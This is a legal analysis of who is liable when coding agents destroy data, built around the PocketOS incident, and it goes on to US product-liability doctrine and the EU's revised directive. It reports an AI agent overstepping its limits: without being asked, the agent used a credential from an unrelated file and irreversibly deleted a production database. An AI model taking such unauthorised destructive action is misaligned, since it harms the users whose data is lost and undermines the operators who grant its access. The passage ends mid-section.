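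## Dividing responsibility among model maker, tool maker, host and user

A user who loses data to a coding agent may be able to sue several companies. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 involved a model maker, a tool maker, a host and a user, and both the user and the host published long accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway kept PocketOS's data.

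The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete live data. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

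On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He also contacted lawyers and published his account on X.

The data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane's later comment that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company then changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

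As of 5 December 2026, no one appears to have sued over the deletion. This is probably because the data was recovered and tort law rarely covers what PocketOS still lost, a weekend and a lot of repair work.

### Where the accounts differ

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token gives full control, and customers had requested narrower ones for years | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account |
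| The backups | They disappeared with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| The interface | Railway encourages AI agents to use it | The agent used an old endpoint that lacked the usual delay; the newer connection for agents offers a fixed set of tools |
| The response | No answer on recovery after more than 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected |

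The two sides disagree less about the token than they appear to. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave the token more power than the work required. On backups, Crane quotes a warning in Railway's own manual that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a customer who read it would not expect an off-site copy.

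Both versions of the response time could be true, since Railway counts its 30 minutes from its conversation with Crane, not from the deletion. Crane is also inconsistent on this point, quoting a reply from Cooper in the post but later complaining that Cooper had not responded publicly. A court would want to see the messages.

### Railway, Cursor and Anthropic

Railway would first argue that hosting is a service. But if a judge treated the API as a product, the design claim against Railway would be the strongest in the case. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, so a safer design was feasible and in use. Railway could answer that customers' automated scripts relied on the API acting at once. A delay would be a real drawback for those customers, but few scripts need to delete a production database immediately.

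The failure-to-warn claim is nearly as strong, given what Abdelwahab concedes about tokens. A manufacturing claim is weaker because Abdelwahab writes that the API had always carried out any authenticated command, which makes immediate deletion part of the design. Cooper's first reaction, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", does suggest a departure from what Railway intended.

The claim against Cursor depends on how its guardrails worked. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that says guardrails can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". If a guardrail should have caught this request and a bug let it through, Crane has a manufacturing defect claim. If the guardrails never checked requests to outside services, Crane has a design defect claim, which the advertising supports by raising users' expectations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts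 design claims of this kind, based on weak guardrails or the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions.

One of the rules that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. A request to Railway is not a Git command, so the rule did not cover it. Crane makes the better point that instructions in a system prompt are only advisory, so enforcement has to happen outside the prompt.

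Anthropic's part was its model's misjudgment in making a deletion that nobody had requested, using a credential from an unrelated file. If the servers ran the weights as released, there was no manufacturing defect. A design defect claim would need a safer model for comparison, and Crane stresses that PocketOS was already paying for the model he considered the best on the market.

PocketOS could also be a defendant. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the company as both the agent's deployer and a party harmed by the agent, with the rental companies as further victims. The rental companies bought their software from PocketOS, so their most direct claim is against PocketOS for breach of contract.

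### When the model is a component

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) limits the liability of companies that make parts for other companies' products. A component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, responsibility for the finished product stays with the company that assembled it. Mintz's *California Supreme Court Considers Component Parts Doctrine* (2014) describes the rule as a bar on strict liability for component makers, which omits both exceptions.

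Without this rule, component sellers would have to "scrutinize another's product" and become expert enough to review the decisions of the business responsible for it, according to a comment on section 5 quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports*. A model maker is in much the same position, because a company that sells the same model to thousands of tool makers can't inspect every scaffold.

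So if Cursor let the model run any command without a check, Cursor is responsible for that under section 5. Anthropic could still be liable if the model itself was defective, for instance because it used stray credentials far more often than a reasonably designed model would. It could also be liable if its engineers had helped write Cursor's permission rules or tuned the model to Cursor's scaffold. Selling access to the model and publishing a general guide would not be enough. Section 5 does not divide responsibility when one company makes both the model and the tool, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

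The Supreme Court of California limited the component rule in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016). Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from materials that several companies had supplied to the foundry. The suppliers could not use the rule, because Ramos alleged that the materials had hurt him directly and not as part of a finished product. A business that connects a model to its own scaffold could make a similar argument after losing data, since no other company sold it a finished agent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the business, unlike Ramos, did the assembling.

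Component makers can also owe warnings to people they never deal with. In *Webb v. Special Electric*, the Supreme Court of California considered a supplier of raw asbestos whose customers made it into other products. The supplier could satisfy its duty to warn by selling to a buyer that knew the danger, if it reasonably relied on that buyer to warn the products' users. A model maker doesn't control the interface that Cursor's users see, so relying on Cursor to warn them seems reasonable, though relying on a one-person startup would be harder to defend.

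### Users who turn approvals off

Many users let their agents run commands without asking for approval. A maker will call this misuse or modification of the product, and states differ on who bears the burden of proof. New Jersey's model jury charge requires the plaintiff to show that nobody had substantially altered the product, meaning changed its design or function in a way that also significantly affects its safety.

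Under the California jury instruction in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the maker must prove that the misuse or change was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Ordinary misuse is not a complete defence, but a jury can reduce the award because of it, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*.

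Turning approvals off with a switch the maker provides is hardly extraordinary, and may not be a modification. Under North Carolina's pattern jury instructions, the modification defence requires a change that the maker didn't expressly consent to or that went against its instructions. A maker that puts the setting in a menu has consented to its use. A user who edits the scaffold's code to remove a check the maker meant to be permanent is in a much worse position, like someone who saws the guard off a power tool.

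In most cases, then, the approval setting affects the user's share of the blame, and how much should depend on what the agent could reach. Turning approvals off is sensible on a disposable test machine but a serious risk on a computer that holds the keys to a live database. Crane's post leaves out whether the agent was allowed to run commands without approval, and Cursor's lawyers would ask about that early on.

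### Blaming what happened later

A company can also argue that someone else's later conduct was the real cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider the later conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. Cursor couldn't use this defence to blame Railway, because Railway built its endpoint long before the agent used it.

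Railway could point to the agent's request, which came later. But Crane notes that Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents only the day before. A host that invites agents onto its platform can't easily argue that an agent's mistaken request was extraordinary.

Railway would also have to say who the law should treat as having made the request. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so the law attributes their actions to the people or companies behind them. More than one company can be behind the same action. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed on the theory that both an employer and Workday, the supplier of its applicant-screening software, could be liable.

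### Open-weight models in another company's scaffold

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and build an agent around them. Axios asks who should pay if a business does this using a cloud provider's computers and the agent then harms another company.

The business that built the agent seems the natural one to hold responsible, because it chose the model, could test it, and wrote the rules about what the agent may do. If it also retrained the model's weights, it has changed the product. The law firm McCarter & English compares this to a distributor modifying physical goods, which makes the distributor liable in its own right and lets the original maker argue that the defect arose later.

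If the weights are unchanged, the lab that released them is a component maker under section 5. Like the maker of a free scaffold, it could also argue that it didn't distribute them commercially. The lab can't update downloaded copies and may have no way to warn the people using them.

A cloud provider that only rents out computers bears little of the responsibility. But providers sometimes compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which can change how the model behaves. A plaintiff would then have a claim against the provider as the company that modified the model.

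Open weights make it easier to prove whether retraining or compressing a model raised its error rate, because the original file remains available after the accident and an expert can test both versions. Users of a hosted model usually can't make that comparison once the vendor has withdrawn the model.

### Logs and reruns

After a loss like PocketOS's, the evidence is scattered. The user's computer holds the token file and perhaps a record of the session. The tool maker may have the prompts and tool requests, the model maker may have what the model received and returned, and the host should have the request that deleted the data. Companies delete logs on a schedule, so someone has to tell them to keep the relevant ones before they are deleted. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 15 state attorneys general ordered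 OpenAI to preserve all its material on the Hugging Face break-in. A small business has to send its own preservation letter, and needs to know which companies to send it to.

Even a complete log may not show what happened. In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) recorded Claude Code on Windows in three ways at once: the traffic between scaffold and model, the scaffold's own log, and the operating system's record of which programs started. For an ordinary command, the three records agreed. When a command contained a placeholder for the computer's name, only the operating system recorded the actual name. A dummy tool that did nothing but report success produced a normal entry in the scaffold's log.

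In another run, the operating system recorded 27 program starts that were missing from both other records. One was a calculator opened by a badly formed command. The scaffold had started the other 26, including many Git commands, for its own purposes. Someone investigating an undisclosed background process would miss all 27 by reading only the scaffold's log.

These experiments assumed an attacker with full control of the computer, but the placeholder result does not depend on an attacker. It also applies to links between folders, like those in the case of the 48,218 deleted files, because the log can record a harmless-looking path that leads somewhere else. The operating system's record is better evidence, but few users will have one because someone must switch it on before the accident, and in Holmwood's tests a session with a single tool call produced about 900 events.

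Running the task again is of limited use because a model's output varies from run to run, so the same request can end in a deletion once and go well the next time. The files and the conversation may also have changed, and the vendor may have replaced the model. In PocketOS's case, the same request to Railway would no longer delete anything immediately.

Suppose an expert could recreate the original conditions exactly, and the model makes the fatal mistake once in 1,000 runs. The chance that 100 reruns all avoid the mistake is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The expert would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few reruns without the mistake are therefore weak evidence that the model was not at fault.

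### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a long apology that listed rules it had broken and included the line "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presents the apology as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many readers probably found it the most convincing part of the story.

The model's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model has no access to a record of the calculations behind its earlier output. It generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, which by then included the deletion and an accusing question from Crane. It would probably have produced much the same apology if a scaffold bug had swapped one volume's identifier for another.

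An agent's apology can't help a court decide what went wrong, because similar apologies follow very different accidents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports one after the deletion of the 48,000 files, and William Baude received one after losing his syllabus.

The text can still suggest things to check. The agent's admission that it hadn't read Railway's documentation is easy to test against the log of pages and files it opened, but its claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging is much harder to test. If the model had written down that guess before sending the request, the earlier text would be better evidence, though it still might not reflect what determined the request.

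A plaintiff might offer the agent's confession as an admission by Cursor or Anthropic. But attributing an agent's actions to a company doesn't make the agent's explanations reliable, and either company would ask the judge to keep the text from the jury.

Plaintiffs may not need to show why the model acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. In the PocketOS incident, the request, the token and the missing delay explain most of what happened.

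### Splitting a $200,000 loss

Suppose that another company suffers the same kind of deletion but never gets its data back. Its loss is $200,000, and no contract term or rule about financial loss stands in the way. A jury assigns 40% of the responsibility to the host, 20% to the tool maker, 10% to the model maker and 30% to the user. (The shares are invented.)

Under comparative fault, the user's share of the fault reduces the award. Most states apply this rule to strict liability as well as negligence, and California has done so since 1978. Of the $200,000 loss, the user bears $60,000 and can claim the other $140,000. The host's share is $80,000, the tool maker's $40,000 and the model maker's $20,000.

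Suppose the tool maker is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $140,000 from any liable defendant, and the defendants settle the shares among themselves. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the user gets $100,000. Some states instead divide the tool maker's unpaid $40,000 among everyone else at fault, including the user.

| Rule when the tool maker can't pay | Host pays | Model maker pays | User recovers |
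|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $112,000 | $28,000 | $140,000 |
| Missing share spread over all, including the user | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The top row assumes that the host and the model maker divide the missing share in proportion to their blame. Until they do, the user could demand the whole $140,000 from the model maker, which was only 10% responsible. That makes a wealthy lab worth suing even over a small mistake, and it is one reason many states have restricted joint and several liability, though California keeps it for financial losses.

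The user's share of the blame can matter even more than the choice of rule. If the jury had assigned the user 55%, the user could still claim $90,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars recovery by plaintiffs who are more than half responsible.

If a user in Crane's position sued, the defendants would point out that the user left the token where a testing agent could find it and had no recent independent backup. Crane could reply that Railway never made the token's power clear. Under the comments to section 17 of the Restatement (Third), failing to discover a defect counts against a user only if the failure was careless.

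Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. This division doesn't fit the PocketOS case, where the host could have prevented the loss by using a delay it had already built. It is more persuasive when the damage comes from a subtle mistake in new code, because hosts and permission rules are unlikely to catch such a mistake.

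### California's AB 316

Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 added on 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used the agent cannot raise that as a defence. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* has the full text.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no case in which the defence that an AI acted autonomously had succeeded. Its example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

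Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read AB 316 as excluding any evidence about an AI system. Amendments in September 2025 addressed that concern, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their claim. AB 316 therefore rules out an argument that had never worked, which mainly saves years of litigation over it, but does not resolve the harder questions. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cites AB 316 in its complaint, so the case may produce an early ruling on the law.

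AB 316 would bar Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS from blaming the agent's autonomy, because Anthropic developed the model, Cursor developed the agent, and PocketOS used it. PocketOS would lose that argument if its own customers sued. Oddly, the law may still leave the argument open to Railway, which did not develop, modify or use the agent. Railway could then repeat Cooper's description of the event, quoted by Leib, as a "rogue customer AI". That probably wouldn't help Railway much, because a jury would still ask why the API deleted the data at once.

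### When the agent's code injures a stranger

Suppose a company that makes warehouse lifts has a coding agent write the control software, and a mistake in the code causes a lift to fall on a visitor. Because the injury is physical, the limits on claims for financial loss don't apply.

The lift company is the manufacturer because it designed, assembled and sold the lift, regardless of whether an employee, a contractor or a program produced a particular part. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), even a company that sells somebody else's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer. If the code departs from the company's written specification, the visitor can plead a manufacturing defect, and careful code review is then no defence. In California, AB 316 would also stop the company from arguing that the AI caused the accident autonomously.

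It is less clear whether the visitor can also sue the agent's vendor. A court could treat the generated code as a component, which would bring in section 5. The vendor would reply that it sold access to a tool and that the lift company asked for this code, tested it and chose to use it. That makes the vendor look more like a toolmaker than a component supplier.

A lathe maker can be liable when a defective lathe cuts bad bolts, but someone has to prove the lathe was defective, and one bad bolt isn't enough. Likewise, one bad function among millions doesn't prove that an agent is defective. The visitor would need more, such as evidence that the agent regularly left out a particular safety check. The vendor could also argue that the lift company should have caught the mistake, but failing to spot a bug is common, so it is unlikely to count as extraordinary later conduct.

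A jury would probably put most of the blame on the lift company, which knew what the code was for and could test it on a real lift. The vendor's share should rise if it advertised the agent for safety-critical work.

The case changes if the warehouse's own staff used the agent to alter the software of a lift the warehouse had bought. The warehouse sold nothing, so it isn't a manufacturer, and the visitor would sue it for negligence. In New Jersey, the lift's maker could argue that the change was a substantial alteration, since it affected how the lift worked and how safe it was. In California, the maker would have to prove that the change was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. That would be difficult if the maker had supplied the software in a form customers could edit.

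Agent-written code can also end up in a product without its publisher intending it. If a volunteer publishes such code online for free and the lift company copies it into its controls, the lift company is still the manufacturer. The volunteer sold nothing and may never know about the lift.

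## The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive settles several questions that are still open for coding agents in the United States. It counts software as a product, uses one test for every kind of defect, and stops vendors from limiting their liability in their terms. But only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover data used for work, so PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, would have had no claim.

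### From the 1985 rules to December 2026

The EU introduced strict liability for defective products in 1985. It has replaced those rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known here as the 2024 Directive. A directive sets the results that member states' laws must achieve, and each country must then transpose it (write it into national law).

Under both the 1985 Directive and the 2024 Directive that replaces it, the claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. The 1985 text didn't mention software, so lawyers argued over whether software was a product. It also had no provisions on lost data, on access to the manufacturer's evidence, or on when a court may presume a defect. The 2024 Directive adds all of these. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, the new Directive also removes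 a €500 threshold for property damage and caps on liability for injuries.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive* notes that a recent correction changed it. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

That cut-off is hard to apply to an agent that a vendor launched in 2025 and still updates every week. An update brings the agent under the new rules if the update is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the vendor's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must add or increase a hazard. An update that let an agent delete cloud databases, when it could previously edit only local files, might qualify, but a bug fix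 wouldn't. Oddly, a vendor that predicted the change in its first risk assessment could keep the agent under the older rules. A customer who first downloads the agent on 10 December could argue that their copy is a new product, because EU safety law dates each unit of a physical product separately, but it isn't clear that this applies to software.

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025 and was the only country to have transposed the directive by 24 June 2026. By June, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published drafts. Faegre Drinker found no significant progress in 13 other countries, including France, Spain and Poland, although Jones Day counted drafts in Poland and Lithuania that month. Some of these countries may have passed laws since. Germany's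 parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October and that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

In a country that misses the deadline, a user generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but judges have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The European Commission can start proceedings against the government. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the first step in cases about other directives was a formal letter giving the government two months to respond.

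### Software, services and free code

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Software counts whether the user installs it, reaches it through the cloud or pays for it by subscription. A vendor therefore can't avoid the directive by calling a hosted agent a service.

The Directive still doesn't cover ordinary services, but a digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls its integration. A manufacturer doesn't become responsible for an outside service merely by allowing a connection to it or recommending certain brands. So a tool maker whose agent can log in to a user's hosting account isn't normally liable for the host's defects, though it could be liable if it presented the host's connector as part of its own product.

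Information isn't a product either. The preamble lists e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples, which resembles the American distinction between what software does and the ideas it conveys. The preamble also states that software can cause damage "through its execution", so if a vendor argued that code written by its agent is only text, the argument should fail once the code runs. The user can also sue over the agent itself, without claiming that the code is a product.

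The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer posts a scaffold online and a company later builds it into a product, the company is liable for the scaffold's bugs and the volunteer is not. The exemption ends when the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. A vendor that gives away its scaffold to sell access to its model is almost certainly acting commercially. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, doubts that even a free download on a company's website would be exempt, though he isn't certain.

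Labs that release open-weight models have a weaker claim to the open-source exemption than the volunteer does. The exemption requires openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Some model licences restrict use, and a file of weights is not obviously source code.

### Who can claim, and for what

Article 5 covers only damage suffered by natural persons, meaning human beings, so a company can't claim for its own loss. An heir, an insurer that has paid the victim, or a group acting for many victims can sometimes bring the claim instead of the victim.

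Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes"

The preamble gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example of lost data, so a European user doesn't have to argue that files are property. Compensation includes the cost of recovering or restoring the files. If the user can restore everything from a backup at no cost, there is normally no loss to compensate.

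The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for objects. Suppose a defective charger destroys a laptop that a freelance designer uses for both work and watching films. The designer can claim for the laptop because it wasn't used only for work, but can't claim for any file on it that was used for work, even if the file was also used privately. The European Parliament and Council say they excluded such data to avoid "litigation in an excessive number of cases".

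Neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy triggers liability by itself. A victim who suffers a listed kind of damage can claim all the material losses that follow from it, such as income lost after an injury. Compensation for non-material loss, such as pain or distress, depends on national law.

### One test of defect

A product is defective under article 7 if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed factors. One is compliance with safety and cybersecurity rules, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act's reporting duties began on 11 September, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

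| Factor in article 7 | Possible evidence about a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Presentation and characteristics, including design and instructions | Default permissions, approval screens, the manual |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Users who approve commands without reading them |
| Ability to learn or gain features after release | Memory of earlier sessions, newly added tools |
| Foreseeable effect of other products used with it | Hosting accounts and outside tools |
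| When it left the maker's control | The history of updates |
| Safety and cybersecurity requirements | A breach of a mandatory rule |
| Recalls and other safety interventions | A version that the vendor withdrew |
| Needs of the intended users | Beginners who don't know that a command is permanent |
| For a product meant to prevent damage, failure to do so | A sandbox that lets a deletion through |

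The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but it depends on what the public is entitled to expect rather than what users actually expect. So if agents keep deleting the wrong folders, people may come to expect it, but they could still be entitled to expect better.

An American lawyer suing over a scaffold bug, such as the cleanup routine that deletes the wrong folder, has to choose between a manufacturing defect and a design defect. Article 7 doesn't require that choice. People are entitled to expect that a cleanup routine won't erase a folder it was never meant to touch, and it doesn't matter how many copies have the same bug.

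A model's misjudgment is harder to treat as a defect. Suppose that the scaffold works as written but the model, which handles the same request safely 999 times in 1,000, outputs a command that deletes a folder of family photographs. The user can rely on a passage in the preamble that says a manufacturer that designs a product able "to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The vendor can answer that this passage explains the factor about learning after release, and that most models' weights don't change after release. It can also argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection, and that under article 7 a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists.

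The user's reading seems closer to the passage's purpose, since the preamble also refers to a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so a judge would still have to decide whether one deletion in 1,000 runs is acceptable. The judge would probably consider the missing safeguards and the size of the loss, much as an American jury would when weighing risks and benefits.

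If an agent ran an undisclosed background process, such as a nightly deletion of old project copies, the user would cite the agent's presentation and instructions. These didn't mention the deletions, so the user was entitled to expect the copies to stay. Disclosing the deletions in the manual might not protect the vendor from liability because, under the Directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The hidden marker in Claude Code would still fall outside the Directive, because it destroyed nothing and the Directive leaves privacy to other laws.

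Courts may still reason with the three categories. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice discussed design, manufacturing and instruction defects under the 1985 rules and asked whether a safer design had been feasible. A German user who claims that an agent's design is defective should still expect a dispute over safer alternatives, but won't lose for choosing the wrong category.

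### The companies that must pay

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that caused the defect. For a coding agent, that usually means the tool maker and, if the model was defective, the model maker. A company that puts its name on somebody else's agent counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control and supplies it to others. Januschewsky expects this to apply to developers who rework an open-source project and sell it as their own.

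A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. For example, a model maker could use this defence if the tool maker had removed every check on deletions.

Liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the victim receives. If a host's interface erased a family's photographs as soon as a defective agent sent the request, the agent's maker would owe the whole loss and could then pursue the host under national law. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. The preamble gives the example of failing to install an update, and a vendor would surely argue that failing to keep a backup also counts.

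Many leading agents come from American companies. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, and sometimes a warehouse and dispatch company. These provisions suit physical goods better than downloaded software. When a user in Prague subscribes directly to a vendor in San Francisco, there may be no importer, and no warehouse is involved. The user would then depend on the vendor having a representative or subsidiary in Europe, or would have to enforce a judgment in the United States.

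American product liability law generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. The Directive also covers a company that makes a product for its own use and puts it into service in the EU in the course of business. A hosting company that built its own coding agent to maintain customers' servers could therefore be liable as a manufacturer if the agent wiped a customer's private files.

### Evidence and presumptions

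Under article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. The article may considerably change practice in much of continental Europe, where courts have traditionally given claimants far less access to a defendant's documents than American courts do.

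A user whose photographs vanished while an agent renamed files might start with the session log and proof that the folder had existed. The user could then ask for the vendor's records of the session, the code for the renaming tool and any tests for wrongful deletions. The court can require the vendor to compile material into a new document and present it in an understandable form. The vendor can also ask for evidence, such as the user's own scripts. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so if a host isn't a defendant, access to its logs depends on national law.

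Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The safety rules can include a requirement that the product keep logs. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes a photo album while renumbering the pages of a document seems to be a good candidate too, though a vendor would say that the agent, unlike a bottle, may have misunderstood its instructions.

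Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, if a coding agent has a bug in how it handles file paths and a folder is missing, the court would normally presume that the bug caused the loss.

The broadest presumption applies when proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning and adds that a claimant needn't explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent deleted the folder because of a defect. That might fall short in a country whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, but it should be enough under this presumption.

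The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions. For example, a record of which program had issued the commands would have been enough to rebut the withdrawn complaint about Claude Code's ten-minute resets.

### Whether the presumptions go too far

The European Parliament and Council argue that the presumptions are justified because manufacturers know far more than victims about how a product works. They say that requiring the usual proof in complex cases would "undermine the effectiveness of the right to compensation". They also say they have not reversed the burden of proof, because the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

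Jones Day, a law firm that writes for businesses, warns that the presumptions may amount to a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof and that Sweden already interprets them that way. It argues that makers of complex products will have to prove in court that their products are safe. It also complains that the Directive never defines "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the same provisions.

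The complaint about the directive's vagueness is fair, and national drafts have added to the problem. The Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty might be enough there. Sweden's draft also appears to let claimants use the malfunction presumption when the malfunction itself is in dispute, whereas the directive's preamble refers to undisputed cases. Companies could therefore face different rules in different countries, even though the directive was meant to make the rules uniform.

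The complaint that the directive reverses the burden of proof is less convincing for coding agents. A user who can show only that a folder disappeared hasn't shown that a defect is likely, because people and their own scripts delete folders too. If the user can show that a defect is likely, the company is much better placed to explain what happened, since it has the code, the test results and often the only full record of the session. The case is harder when the model misjudges something and the vendor can't explain why either. The presumption may well decide the outcome then, and the vendor would in effect be liable because its model is opaque. That seems reasonable if the vendor chose to sell the model, but it is closer to a reversal than the legislators admit.

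### Defences, updates and contract terms

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else, and the manufacturers of nearly all commercial coding agents can do so.

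In a dispute over Anthropic's faulty servers in 2025, the company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the faults arose after the customer subscribed, if they were in software it still controlled. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired can be liable for the damage it causes. Publishing a fix doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a vendor has no reason to delay one for fear of creating evidence.

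Manufacturers can also plead the development risk defence, by proving that nobody, not just the manufacturer, could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. For software, that time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so if researchers discover a flaw a year after release, the manufacturer can lose the defence from then on. The defence would also be of little help to a vendor whose model deletes the wrong folder, because that danger is well known. Countries may withhold the defence in some circumstances. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland planned to exclude it, as its earlier law did, while Germany's draft law kept it except for genetic engineering products.

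Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, and an ordinary update doesn't restart that period.

Article 15 prohibits any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. A cap of one month's subscription fee, or a clause excluding lost data, has no effect on a claim under the Directive. National law can't cap liability either. Companies may still allocate losses among themselves. For example, the maker of a finished product can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small firm that supplied its software.

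### A hobbyist's photographs and a firm's database

Suppose a defective agent deletes two folders, one containing a hobbyist's family photographs and the other a small firm's customer database.

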